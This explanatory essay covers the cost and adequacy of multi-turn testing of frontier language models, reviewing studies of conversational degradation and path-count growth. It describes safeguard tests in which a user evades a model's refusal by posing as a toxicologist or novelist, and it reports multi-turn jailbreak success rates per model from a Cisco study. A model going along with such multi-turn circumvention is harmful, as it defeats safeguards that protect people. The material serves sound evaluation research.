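# The cost of adequately testing frontier language models in multi-turn dialogue

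## What is a multi-turn test, and what would count as enough testing?

A language model produces text in reply to text. Most people use one as a chatbot, in conversations that may run to dozens of messages. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers test frontier models, the most capable of the day, both before and after release. They call such a test an evaluation. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines evaluation as the practice of measuring an AI system's performance or impact. A multi-turn test evaluates how a model behaves over a conversation, while a single-turn test evaluates its answer to one message.

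Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a dinner menu for eight, and it proposes cold noodles with vegetables. In her second message she mentions that one guest has a severe peanut allergy, and the chatbot acknowledges this. They then settle the cooking times, the shopping list and a starter. In her sixth message she asks for a quick sauce for the noodles, and the chatbot gives her a recipe built on peanut butter. The recipe is wrong only because of what she said four messages earlier, so anyone who read just the last exchange would pass it.

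A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, so this conversation has six. A *conversation path* is the particular sequence of messages and replies from first to last; if the chatbot had proposed risotto at turn 1, the conversation would have taken a different path. The chatbot here is the *target model*, the model under test. A tester who wants hundreds of such conversations will rarely type them all by hand, and often has a second language model, the *simulated user*, write the user's messages, with instructions to plan a dinner and mention the allergy early. Afterwards a *judge*, either a person or another model, grades the conversation against a written standard such as "no dish contains an ingredient that the user has ruled out", and needs to see turn 2 to grade turn 6.

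One such test is *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test cases with a scoring rule) for everyday assistance. The user pursues one harmless task throughout, and the safety of the next step depends on facts from earlier in the task. In other multi-turn benchmarks, the danger comes from the user. SafeMT, which *DailySafe* lists for comparison, starts from harmful requests and spreads them over several turns. Harm can also occur without any single turn being faulty. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety check, but the exchange as a whole slowly shapes the student's decisions and emotional dependence. A judge who grades each reply separately will miss this effect, even with the full transcript.

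Papers use different terms and count turns differently. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, call their simulated user a "shadow user" and number every message separately, starting with the opening prompt as zero. Their 11 turns are therefore six by the count above, and their 101 turns are 51.

### Why the same conversation can go differently twice

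In the usual design, the target model has no memory of its own between turns. At each turn, the surrounding software sends it the developer's standing instructions, every user message and every earlier reply. From that text the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The allergy can influence the sauce recipe only because the words about it are still in the text. Some products shorten old messages or add notes from earlier sessions, in which case the model works from the edited text.

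A model uses the whole conversation history to assign probabilities to possible replies, and one reply is then drawn according to those probabilities. After the same five turns, the chatbot might suggest a sesame sauce in most runs and the peanut sauce in one run out of thirty. A tester who ran the conversation once and saw sesame would have learned little. This affects how to read published scores, because *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) notes that researchers commonly report benchmark results from a single run, which leaves little opportunity to study how consistent a model is.

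Random variation in one turn also affects later turns, because each reply becomes part of the history for the next. In their experiments, Salmani and Lewis draw two replies to one opening prompt, then two follow-ups by the simulated user to each reply, and so on. They repeat the procedure with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). Every branch is a conversation that the same two models could have had from the same opening prompt, and the number of branches multiplies with every turn.

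### Static and interactive tests

In a *static test*, the tester writes the user's messages in advance and sends them regardless of how the target model replies. A static version of the dinner conversation has six prepared messages, the last of which asks for a noodle sauce. If the model proposes risotto at turn 1, that request makes no sense. In an *interactive test*, the next user message depends on the model's last reply, so a simulated user who was offered risotto would ask about stock.

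*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) describes the typical static benchmark as a fixed input with a unique reference answer, which lets researchers compare models under one standardised setting. Interactive tests lose some of this advantage because two target models no longer face the same conversation, and their scores also depend on the skill of the simulated user.

Whether a test is static or interactive does not depend on whether a human or a program does the testing. For Ibrahim and colleagues, an automated test with a realistic simulated user can count as interactive, provided that researchers check its findings against real users, while a study with human participants that examines only single replies is static. Their usage differs a little from the definition above, since they tie "static" closely to single-turn testing. By the definition here, a scripted six-turn conversation is also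 static, because the model's replies cannot change the user's later messages.

### Ability, tendency and resistance to misuse

Tests also differ in what the tester wants to learn. A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do when it has help to do its best. For example, a tester might check whether the model can find the fault in a long program when an engineer answers its questions, supplies test results and lets it try again. *Elicitation* is the tester's effort to bring out an ability or behaviour that the model may have, and in a capability evaluation the tester wants as much of it as possible.

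An *alignment evaluation* measures what a model tends to do when left to choose, including whether it deceives or acts against instructions. For example, a tester might give the model a bookkeeping job, supply a document at turn 8 showing that a figure the model gave at turn 3 was wrong, and see whether the model reports the error unprompted. Tendencies may be harder to test than abilities, partly because helping the model can change the behavior the tester wants to observe.

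A *safeguard test* measures whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests when a user tries to get around its refusals. For example, a user asks how to make a poison, and the model refuses. Over the next ten turns, the user asks again while posing as a toxicologist, then a novelist, then a worried parent.

The same conversation can serve more than one purpose. The dinner conversation tests whether the model can keep track of an allergy if it includes the instruction "check every dish against the guests' needs", and whether the model does so unprompted if it leaves the instruction out. Researchers use these labels loosely. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, count nearly any test of the AI system taken by itself as capability evaluation, including tests of whether it reproduces stereotypes.

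### Four standards of adequacy

Weidinger and colleagues observe that an evaluator always judges results against some baseline of what is good, fair or "safe enough". The adequacy of a test depends on whether the tester has looked at enough conversations to support that judgement. People who call a test adequate or inadequate may have any of four requirements in mind.

The strictest is the *exhaustive standard*, which requires the tester to run every conversation path to find out whether any failure exists. Nobody can meet it for open conversation, but a tester can meet it for a small set of paths. Salmani and Lewis graded every reply in their branching trees of short conversations, and they call this phase exhaustive, which is accurate for the trees themselves. But each tree includes only two of the vast number of replies the model could have given at each point, so even a tree with no unsafe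 replies would not show whether the model fails on other paths. For long conversations, they sampled individual paths instead.

A tester who cannot run every possible conversation may still try to run one of each kind. *Coverage* is the share of relevantly different kinds of conversation that a test set includes, and the *coverage standard* requires every relevant kind at least once. For the dinner planner, the kinds might include one in which the user states an allergy outright, one in which she implies it in a story about last year's party, and one in which she mentions it and later takes it back. Meeting the standard shows that the tester has checked every relevant kind of conversation that anyone knows to look for.

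However, that list will omit failures that nobody anticipated. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only risks that their makers knew and defined in advance. The makers of only 34% state which risks they leave out. The paper's examples of useful disclosure include one benchmark's statement that it excludes manipulation over several turns. Sampling is a second difficulty. If each kind is run only once, testers will usually miss a failure that occurs in a tenth of runs.

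Someone deciding whether to release a product will often care most about how frequently it fails. The *failure rate* is the share of conversations, drawn from a stated population, in which the unwanted behaviour occurs. The *failure-rate standard* requires an upper bound on that share with a stated confidence. For example, a tester might report with 95% confidence that, when English-speaking adults plan meals with a chatbot, fewer than one in a thousand conversations contains a dish the user has ruled out. The 95% means that the method would give a true bound in at least 95% of repetitions. The bound applies only to the population sampled, so a result from users who write six messages does not carry over to users who write forty. The size of the random sample needed depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out, not on the number of possible paths, so this standard can be feasible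 when the exhaustive one is not.

Much published work falls short of this standard. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data), and that some present the share of failures on chosen prompts as if it were the probability of unsafe behaviour. They recommend using plainer terms, such as "observed frequency", and adjusting for how common each kind of request is in real use. Salmani and Lewis do measure rates, but only over conversations that one type of persistent simulated user generates from two harmful opening prompts. Those rates are informative about persistence but don't estimate what the public will encounter.

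Hostile users try something, see how the model responds and adjust. Testers imitate them with *adaptive search*, which uses earlier results to find conversations likely to show a chosen behaviour. A *query budget* limits how many calls they may make to the target model. Under the *search standard*, testing is enough when a determined searcher with a stated budget has found no failure. The aim is to learn whether someone who wants the failure could produce it within that budget. A useful report also describes who searched and with what tools, because a specialist can test more thoroughly with a thousand calls than a beginner can.

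Searching for a failure is different from measuring how often failures occur, and Salmani and Lewis say explicitly that they are measuring. Automated attacks aim to maximise success and generally stop once they succeed, whereas Salmani and Lewis continue their conversations past the first unsafe reply so that they can track the rate from turn to turn. A successful search proves that a failure exists, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it. If the search is unsuccessful, we learn that this searcher found no failure with this budget, which is useful but far from proof that none exists.

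One model can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose the dinner planner forgets the allergy only when the user has switched languages twice, which happens in one conversation in a million. The model meets a failure-rate standard of one in a thousand. It also meets the coverage standard if, as is likely, nobody thought to list language switching. It fails the exhaustive standard, and the result of a search depends on whether the searcher tries a second language. The following sections compare testing practice with all four standards.

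### The habit of testing single replies

For most of the field's history, safety testers judged one reply at a time. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal et al., 2024) surveyed more than 200 evaluations published between 2018 and the end of 2023 and found that most focused on "AI system outputs in isolation". *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets from June 2018 to December 2024. Of these, 88 contained chat-style prompts such as questions and instructions, 24 contained multiple-choice questions, and 9 contained text for the model to complete. Very few contained natural exchanges between users and models.

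Ibrahim and colleagues, drawing on the review by Röttger's group and the 2023 survey by Weidinger's, conclude that most safety evaluations assess individual responses to researcher-written prompts. Evaluators who did use several turns often assumed a malicious user. The conclusion seems right, but the reviews cited here don't support putting a percentage on it. Röttger and colleagues sorted datasets by format and purpose but did not count turns. When Rauh and colleagues write "in isolation" in their survey, they mean apart from users and society, which is broader than apart from earlier messages. Outsiders also can't easily see private testing. Of the 16 model releases with safety results that Röttger and colleagues examined in 2024, 11 relied on undisclosed data.

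By 2026 multi-turn tests had become much more common, but single-response testing persisted. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a multi-turn benchmark for models that carry out tasks, still describes tests of single responses as the most mature part of the field. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that major laboratories often report static benchmark scores when they release a model. According to Salmani and Lewis, existing multi-turn benchmarks typically use short, pre-constructed dialogues, most often of three to ten turns.

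## Do single-prompt tests predict behaviour in long conversations?

Testers could run thousands of cheap single prompts and skip the long conversations if a model's score on one message predicted its behaviour over many. Researchers check this by giving a model the same task as a single prompt and as a conversation, then comparing the results. The gaps they have found since 2025 range from almost nothing to most of the score, depending mainly on what the model has to do in the later turns.

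### One instruction delivered in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared single-prompt and multi-turn performance in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, and much of the later work builds on their comparison. The paper was first released in May 2025 and was published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They took instructions from existing single-prompt benchmarks and split each into "shards" that carry one element of the original. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get to 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the building rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

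The small model GPT-4o-mini plays a user who has all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the target model's last reply. The software scores each attempted answer. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out, and the target model gets credit for its best attempt. This scoring gives the model an advantage in conversation, because a single prompt allows only one attempt. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors that disadvantaged the target model in fewer than 2% of them.

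The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of about twenty documents. Laban and colleagues prepared about 600 instructions and ran each one ten times per condition on each of 15 models, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The models, all from early 2025 or before, include GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, along with much smaller ones.

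Every model scored lower on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces. Scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the single-prompt score, and the drop for individual models ranged from 34% to 49%. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, and the models kept 95% of their original scores. The rewording therefore explains little of the drop, and most of it comes from spreading the information over several turns.

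An average can fall for two reasons. The model may have become unable to solve the task, or it may solve it on some runs and fail on others. Laban and colleagues separate these with two measures, which they compute for each instruction from its ten scores (each from 0 to 100) and then average:

- *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of the scores, which is roughly how well the model does on a good run.
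- *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is roughly the distance between a good run and a bad one.

Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly lose reliability rather than aptitude when a task moves from a single prompt to a conversation. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same sharded instruction differed by about 50 points.

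That conclusion needs some care, because answers on four of the six tasks are simply right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten single-prompt runs but in only four of ten conversations. Its success rate has fallen by 60%, but the 90th percentile score is 100 in both cases, so the whole fall is counted as unreliability and none as lost aptitude. A model can therefore show a small loss of aptitude and still fail most of the time. The small loss means that the model can still succeed on some runs, which matters for claims about ability but is little help to a user who has the conversation only once.

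Reducing the randomness of a model's output doesn't solve the problem. A model's "temperature" controls how randomly it chooses each token. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 to 2.8, but in sharded conversations unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Models' output still varies slightly at this setting, and the variation builds up from turn to turn.

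The study provides little evidence about long conversations because most of its instructions split into only three to five pieces. In a follow-up with 31 more complex instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did much worse when the information came in two pieces, and splitting it further made comparatively little difference. In an extra translation task, the same two models did about as well when the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. A new sentence barely affects the translation of earlier ones, whereas the melting rate changes the entire answer to the snowball problem. Laban and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs mainly in complex tasks like the snowball problem.

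### Missing ability or misunderstood users?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop is real but dispute the explanation. They argue that a model which answers before it has all the facts is doing what its training rewards, because developers train models to be helpful and penalise evasive replies. On their account, users express themselves in fragments, and the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. They split the model's performance into two factors:

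P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over the possible intentions I

Here C is the conversation so far and R is the response. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a request once the intention is clear, and the second is its success in working out the intention. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the second factor. They claim that larger models cannot fix it, because the conversation does not contain the missing information.

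Liu and colleagues add a "mediator", a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the target model to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single prompts. They reran the four right-or-wrong tasks five times per instruction, and revealed the pieces in a logical order so that a confusing order could not cause the drop.

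| Model | Complete instruction | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% | 62% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For GPT-5.2 on complete instructions, the table gives the mean of its four task scores because the paper's printed average of 92.7% does not match those scores.

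These results show that the models can do many of the failed tasks once something restates the request, which fits the small loss of aptitude in the original study. The target models already had the information they needed, because the user has supplied every piece by the last turn of a sharded conversation, and the mediator works from the same transcript. One of the mediator's learned rules is to collect the facts that the user gave and ignore the AI's replies, which requires careful reading but no knowledge of a particular user's habits. Working out what someone has asked for over several messages looks like a separate ability, and the target models did it badly.

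Forgetting alone does not explain the failure either. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that stored and retrieved facts about the user, its average rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. But the mediator both clarifies the request and removes the target model's own earlier replies from the model's input, so some of the improvement may come from removing those replies.

### The effect of a model's own replies

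Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested that second possibility directly. They also reran the sharding comparison with newer models, using 627 instructions from the same six tasks. They set the temperature to zero and scored only the final answer. On a 100-point scale, the average loss from complete instructions to conversation was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but lost more in conversation than Luna did.

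The two newest models therefore lost less than GPT-4o, but their scores still dropped. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, however, GPT-5.2 lost about 43 points, while the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini lost only 33. The two reruns differ in tasks, scoring and temperature, so their figures can't form a single trend, but neither gives reason to think the problem has gone away.

To isolate the effect of the model's replies, Li and colleagues took finished conversations and replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". The model then answered the final message again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 1.3 to 4.1 points. The effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool calls but fell by 13.3 on Python functions, where the model presumably needed its earlier code. On right-or-wrong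 tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. In a subset of 264 conversations, padding the replacements to the original length left the gain almost unchanged, at 6.8 points instead of 6.9, so the shorter text was not the reason for the gain.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 151, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure probably overstates the influence of single replies, because the researchers had selected conversations with poor results and each had several chances to improve. When they repeated 60 of the most influential edits twice more, 17 did not give the same kind of result each time. The test that replaced the whole history did not select for failure, so it is better evidence that a model's own words affect what it does next. Single-prompt tests cannot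 detect this effect because they contain no earlier replies.

### Requests that make sense alone

Some conversations cause much smaller losses. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) took prompts from AlpacaEval, a single-prompt benchmark, and placed each at the end of a conversation of up to eight user messages. The earlier messages raise related topics, but the last one makes sense without them. GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, so every tested model had the same history. GPT-4.1 then judged each model's final answer against GPT-4's answer to the prompt alone.

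Win rates hardly changed for most of the ten models. GPT-5.2 won 83.5% of comparisons on the bare prompt and 82.1% at the end of a conversation, and GPT-4.1 went from 83.4% to 82.5%. Some models dropped further, including GPT-5 Chat by 5.0 points and Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, by 7.7. Only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places in the ranking, and the models in each pair had been less than two points apart.

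In a second, more sensitive comparison, the judge chose between a model's answer in conversation and its answer to the bare prompt, so 50% would mean no difference. Nine of the ten models scored below 50%, including GPT-5.2 at 47.6%, GPT-5 Chat at 40.2% and Olmo 3.1 32B at 34.0%. These scores reflect a judge's preferences between open-ended answers, so a score of 40% does not mean that the model started making mistakes. Further training on 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations reduced the decline for an early version of Olmo 3 7B, raising its score from 30.1% to 42.9%.

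The design probably makes the gap look smaller, because GPT-4 wrote the history and so the target models never had to deal with their own earlier mistakes. Those mistakes are part of what Li and colleagues measured.

### Instructions that must last

Users often set a rule once and expect the model to keep to it. Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested this with a limit of five sentences per answer. In the single-prompt version, the rule and a question come in the same message. In the other version, the user sets the rule at the start, talks about unrelated topics for several turns and then asks something that invites a long answer, such as the whole rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. Myung ran about 100 dialogues per condition on nine models. Five of them had almost the same single-prompt score:

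| Model | Kept to the limit, single prompt | Kept to the limit, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 24% |

A tester who saw only the first column would have judged these models equally good. The same happened when models had to choose the right tool from six for each request. All nine models scored 99% or 100% on single prompts, but between 37% and 99% in conversations that mixed several topics. Scores fell less on a third task, in which models had to extract the date, time and party size of a restaurant booking while the user changed her mind or chatted about other things. They dropped from 92–100% to 79–89%.

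Myung's conversations last 16 turns at most. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, used 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They collected rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chat logs and gave them to ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In this static test, a judge model checked every reply against the rules in force, so the results show accuracy at each turn, and turn 1 serves as the single-prompt test.

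Average accuracy fell by 26% between turn 1 and turn 50 when models had one rule to follow from the start, by 38% when they had three from the start, and by 63% when the rules were added one at a time. The 63% drop partly reflects a harder task, because models had one rule to follow at turn 1 and three at turn 50. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best, losing no more than 12% with a single rule and 40% when rules were added one at a time.

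When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then fell again, faster than before. Conversation length alone therefore can't explain the decline, and the age of the instruction seems to matter too. When a conversation grew too long for a model to take in, Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest messages, so some models may no longer have had the rule in their input. But accuracy still fell by 27% in a mixed condition where every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

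Myung found no steady effect of conversation length on the five-sentence rule. Accuracy varied between 15% and 40% across conversations of 5 to 11 turns, with small samples at each length. The two studies are compatible if much of the loss in accuracy comes within the first few turns and the rest builds up slowly.

### Refusing harmful requests

The studies so far measure whether a model does what the user wants. Safeguard tests measure whether it refuses when it should, and on these a model can do better or worse in multi-turn conversations than on single prompts. In May 2026, Cisco compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in reports of weak models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the testers sent about 30,000 single prompts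 and made nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks across more than 1,400 conversations. They recorded the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got the model to produce what it should have refused.

Most of the reported rates were higher in multi-turn conversations than in single-prompt tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from about 18% to 73%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the low single digits to nearly 25%. Anthropic's Claude models, which had the strongest single-prompt results, went from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. The highest multi-turn rate was 88%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched off. Switching it on roughly halved the rate.

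Amazon's three Nova models, by contrast, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Single-prompt attacks succeeded relatively often against Nova 2 Lite, but multi-turn attacks succeeded only about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of all 15 models. For more than half of the models, the success rates in the two settings differed by at least 15 percentage points, and the models' ranking also changed between settings.

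If the testers divided the conversations evenly, each model had fewer than 100, so chance could explain the difference between Nova 2 Lite at 8% and the best Claude model at 11%, but not Gemini 3 Pro's rise of 55 points. The comparison between single-prompt and multi-turn results is also less controlled than in the sharding experiments, where the task stayed the same. Help Net Security lists different attack methods for the two settings, so a model like Nova 2 Lite may simply be better at resisting the methods in the multi-turn set. Even so, a buyer who relied on single-prompt results would have underrated Nova's resistance to the multi-turn attacks.

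### What a single-prompt score can stand in for

Two of these studies tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results. Its win rate fell by just over one point when the last message made sense on its own, but its accuracy fell by about 43 points when the user spread a request over several messages. The difference in measures is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A single-prompt score seems to be a fair substitute for a conversation test, at least for ranking models, when each request is self-contained and the conversation is short.

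When a task builds up over several turns, a model's single-prompt score is roughly an upper limit on its score in conversation. No model in the study by Laban and colleagues did better on any task in conversation than with the complete instruction, so a model that fails the single prompt is unlikely to succeed when the same instruction is spread over several turns. But the single-prompt score is a poor guide to how much a particular model's score will drop. On tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 with complete instructions and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.9, but in conversation Gemini scored 36.3 and Llama 45.5. Single-prompt tests of safeguards don't set a similar limit, because the failure rate in conversation can be higher or lower than the rate on single prompts.

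Testers can still save some money by using short multi-turn tests, which catch many failures that a single prompt misses. In the sharding experiment, two turns were enough to cause a large drop in performance, and in most conversations models broke Myung's sentence limit within five turns. Short tests can't fully replace long ones, because accuracy in SEQUOR kept declining over 50 turns.

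## How fast does the number of possible conversations grow?

Some failures appear only in long conversations, so the number of possible long conversations matters. The count starts with the user's messages. Suppose that at each turn of the dinner-planning conversation, the user can add a guest, reject a dish, ask about cooking times or send some other message, with b relevantly different messages to choose from. Two messages are relevantly different if the model might plausibly handle one well and the other badly. She can follow each of her b possible opening messages in b ways, so there are b × b scripts of two turns and bⁿ scripts of n turns.

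If the model can also give m relevantly different replies to each message, every turn multiplies the number of conversation paths by b × m, so there are (bm)ⁿ paths of n turns.

| Turns | User scripts (b = 10) | Conversation paths (b = 10, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 trillion |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ |

At one conversation per second, running all ten billion ten-turn scripts would take about 317 years. Doubling the length to 20 turns squares the number of scripts. Running them all would be unaffordable at any plausible price per conversation, but the number of possible scripts doesn't affect how large a random sample needs to be.

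A tester chooses the script, but the path also depends on the model's replies. If the model can give m = 2 different replies at each turn, a ten-turn script can lead to 1,024 paths, and chance partly determines which of them the tester sees.

### Why counting raw text is misleading

These totals depend on what counts as relevantly different. If a language model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible messages of 50 tokens. That figure is nearly useless because almost all of those strings are nonsense, and most of the rest are rewordings of one another. For example, "One guest can't eat peanuts" and "one of my guests has a peanut allergy" are different strings, but few testers would run both.

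Counting kinds of reply gives far smaller numbers. *NoveltyBench* (2025) measures how varied a model's answers are. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), the model answers each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, and a second model groups equivalent answers. Although the prompts invite varied answers, Claude 3 Opus averaged only 2.04 distinct answers in ten tries and Claude 3.5 Haiku 1.94. Both models are old, but the result makes m = 2 a reasonable starting value for common replies. Ten tries reveal little about uncommon replies, since a reply that the model gives once in a thousand runs will appear in only about 1% of such sets.

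### Entropy and the effective number of replies

A plain count gives a reply that the model almost never produces the same weight as its usual one. *Entropy* corrects for this by weighting each possibility by its probability p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose the chatbot proposes noodles half the time, risotto a quarter of the time, and curry and stew an eighth of the time each. The entropy of its choice is 1.75 bits. Since 2 to the power 1.75 is about 3.4, the choice among these four dishes is as uncertain as a choice among about 3.4 equally likely ones.

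A conversation of n turns has roughly 2^(nH) effective paths, where H is the average entropy in bits of each turn's user message and reply together, given everything said before. If all b messages and all m replies are equally likely, H is log₂(bm) and the formula gives (bm)ⁿ again. If some are much more likely than others, H is smaller and the number of effective paths grows more slowly, though still exponentially. At 3 bits per turn, there are about a billion effective paths of ten turns and about 10¹⁸ of twenty.

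*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the same quantity per token instead of per turn. Its "branching factor" is the effective number of next tokens, averaged over a reply, so a reply of N tokens with branching factor B has about Bᴺ effective versions. The paper mainly studies Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and compares "base" models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to act as assistants.

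The further training divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and in some cases cut it from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. On science and mathematics questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a branching factor of only 1.28. Story writing leaves more freedom, and for one model whose training stages are public, its branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.17.

Even a small branching factor produces many possible replies. At 1.28 per token, a 200-token reply has about 3 × 10²¹ effective versions. That is a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, but far more than the about two distinct answers that NoveltyBench found in other models. Much of the difference is presumably in wording, because the branching factor counts two sentences with the same meaning as two versions.

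These measurements don't give a value of H for conversations. Yang and colleagues mostly studied single replies, where the branching factor usually fell as the reply went on. But when they replaced the model's own earlier text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. It was also higher after feedback that upset part of a model's plan than after feedback that everything was going as expected. A new user message is also text the model didn't write, so each turn may partly restore the branching factor, especially if the user says something surprising.

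An average also doesn't show where the branching happens. Yang and colleagues describe two processes that both have a branching factor of 2. One has two options at each of two steps, while the other has four options at the first step and no branching after that. A tester could cover the second process, but not the first, by varying only the opening.

The larger problem for safety testing is that rare replies add little to entropy, so it is a good guide to how varied ordinary conversations are but not to how many ways a conversation can go wrong. When the chatbot suggests sesame sauce in 29 runs out of 30 and peanut sauce in the other, the entropy of that choice is about 0.21 bits, which corresponds to 1.16 effective replies. The count is barely above one even though the peanut sauce reply is the failure. The published branching factors leave out even more of the rare replies, because Yang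 and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens at each step before they sampled.

### What makes the problem smaller

The first way to reduce the number of conversations is to treat paraphrases as the same message. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) took the failures found by a static multi-turn benchmark and grouped them by the wording of the user's follow-up. Three templates, all variations on "Are you sure? I thought it was something else," accounted for 85% of the failures. A tester could reasonably count these templates as one or two kinds of message. The paper's adaptive search found another kind, in which the user accuses the model of contradicting itself between turns, so a short list of templates can be incomplete.

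Testers can also derive their kinds from real failures. For *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), reviewers read failed conversations from a live product and grouped the recurring causes into six mechanisms. They then checked these against failures they had set aside. Some didn't fit, mainly because they had little to do with keeping track of a conversation.

The tester also needs fewer scripts when topics don't interact. Suppose the user spends five turns on the menu and five on the seating plan, and neither affects the other. The tester can then test each half separately with 100,000 scripts, for a total of 200,000 instead of ten billion. The TURNWISE results suggest that treating topics as independent is often nearly right, since earlier messages on related topics usually made only a small difference to win rates.

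The number of tests needed falls most if each failure depends on only a few turns. The peanut sauce failure depends on two, the one that mentions the allergy and the one that asks for a sauce. A ten-turn conversation contains 45 pairs of turns, and with ten kinds of message each pair can take 100 forms. Testers would then have 4,500 combinations to check instead of ten billion scripts, and each script covers 45 of those combinations.

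### What keeps it large

Order can matter as well as content. A user who says "make everything vegetarian" and then "add my mother's lamb dish" has asked for something different from one who says them in reverse order. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) saw a similar effect when they reviewed failure reports for systems that react to sequences of events. According to *Testing Event Sequences*, failures generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, even if the two weren't adjacent. Ten events that each happen once can occur in 3,628,800 orders.

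Slow drift is harder to capture in a shorter test. No small group of turns is responsible for it, so a tester who shortens the conversation removes the drift they want to measure. In the sharding experiments, Laban and colleagues found that answers grew longer with each attempt, as models made wrong assumptions early and potentially built later attempts on them. Even the correct final answers were longer than those to single prompts. The steady loss of accuracy over 50 turns in SEQUOR looks similar.

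The third difficulty is that some failures have rare triggers. A tester who merges several kinds of message into one is guessing that the model responds to them all in the same way. If the dinner planner overlooks the allergy only after the user has switched languages twice, a tester who merges all languages into one kind of message has excluded that failure from the test.

### Covering arrays

Software engineers have the same counting problem. A program with ten settings of ten values each has ten billion configurations, which is too many to run. Engineers therefore use *combinatorial testing*, choosing a few configurations that together include every small combination of values.

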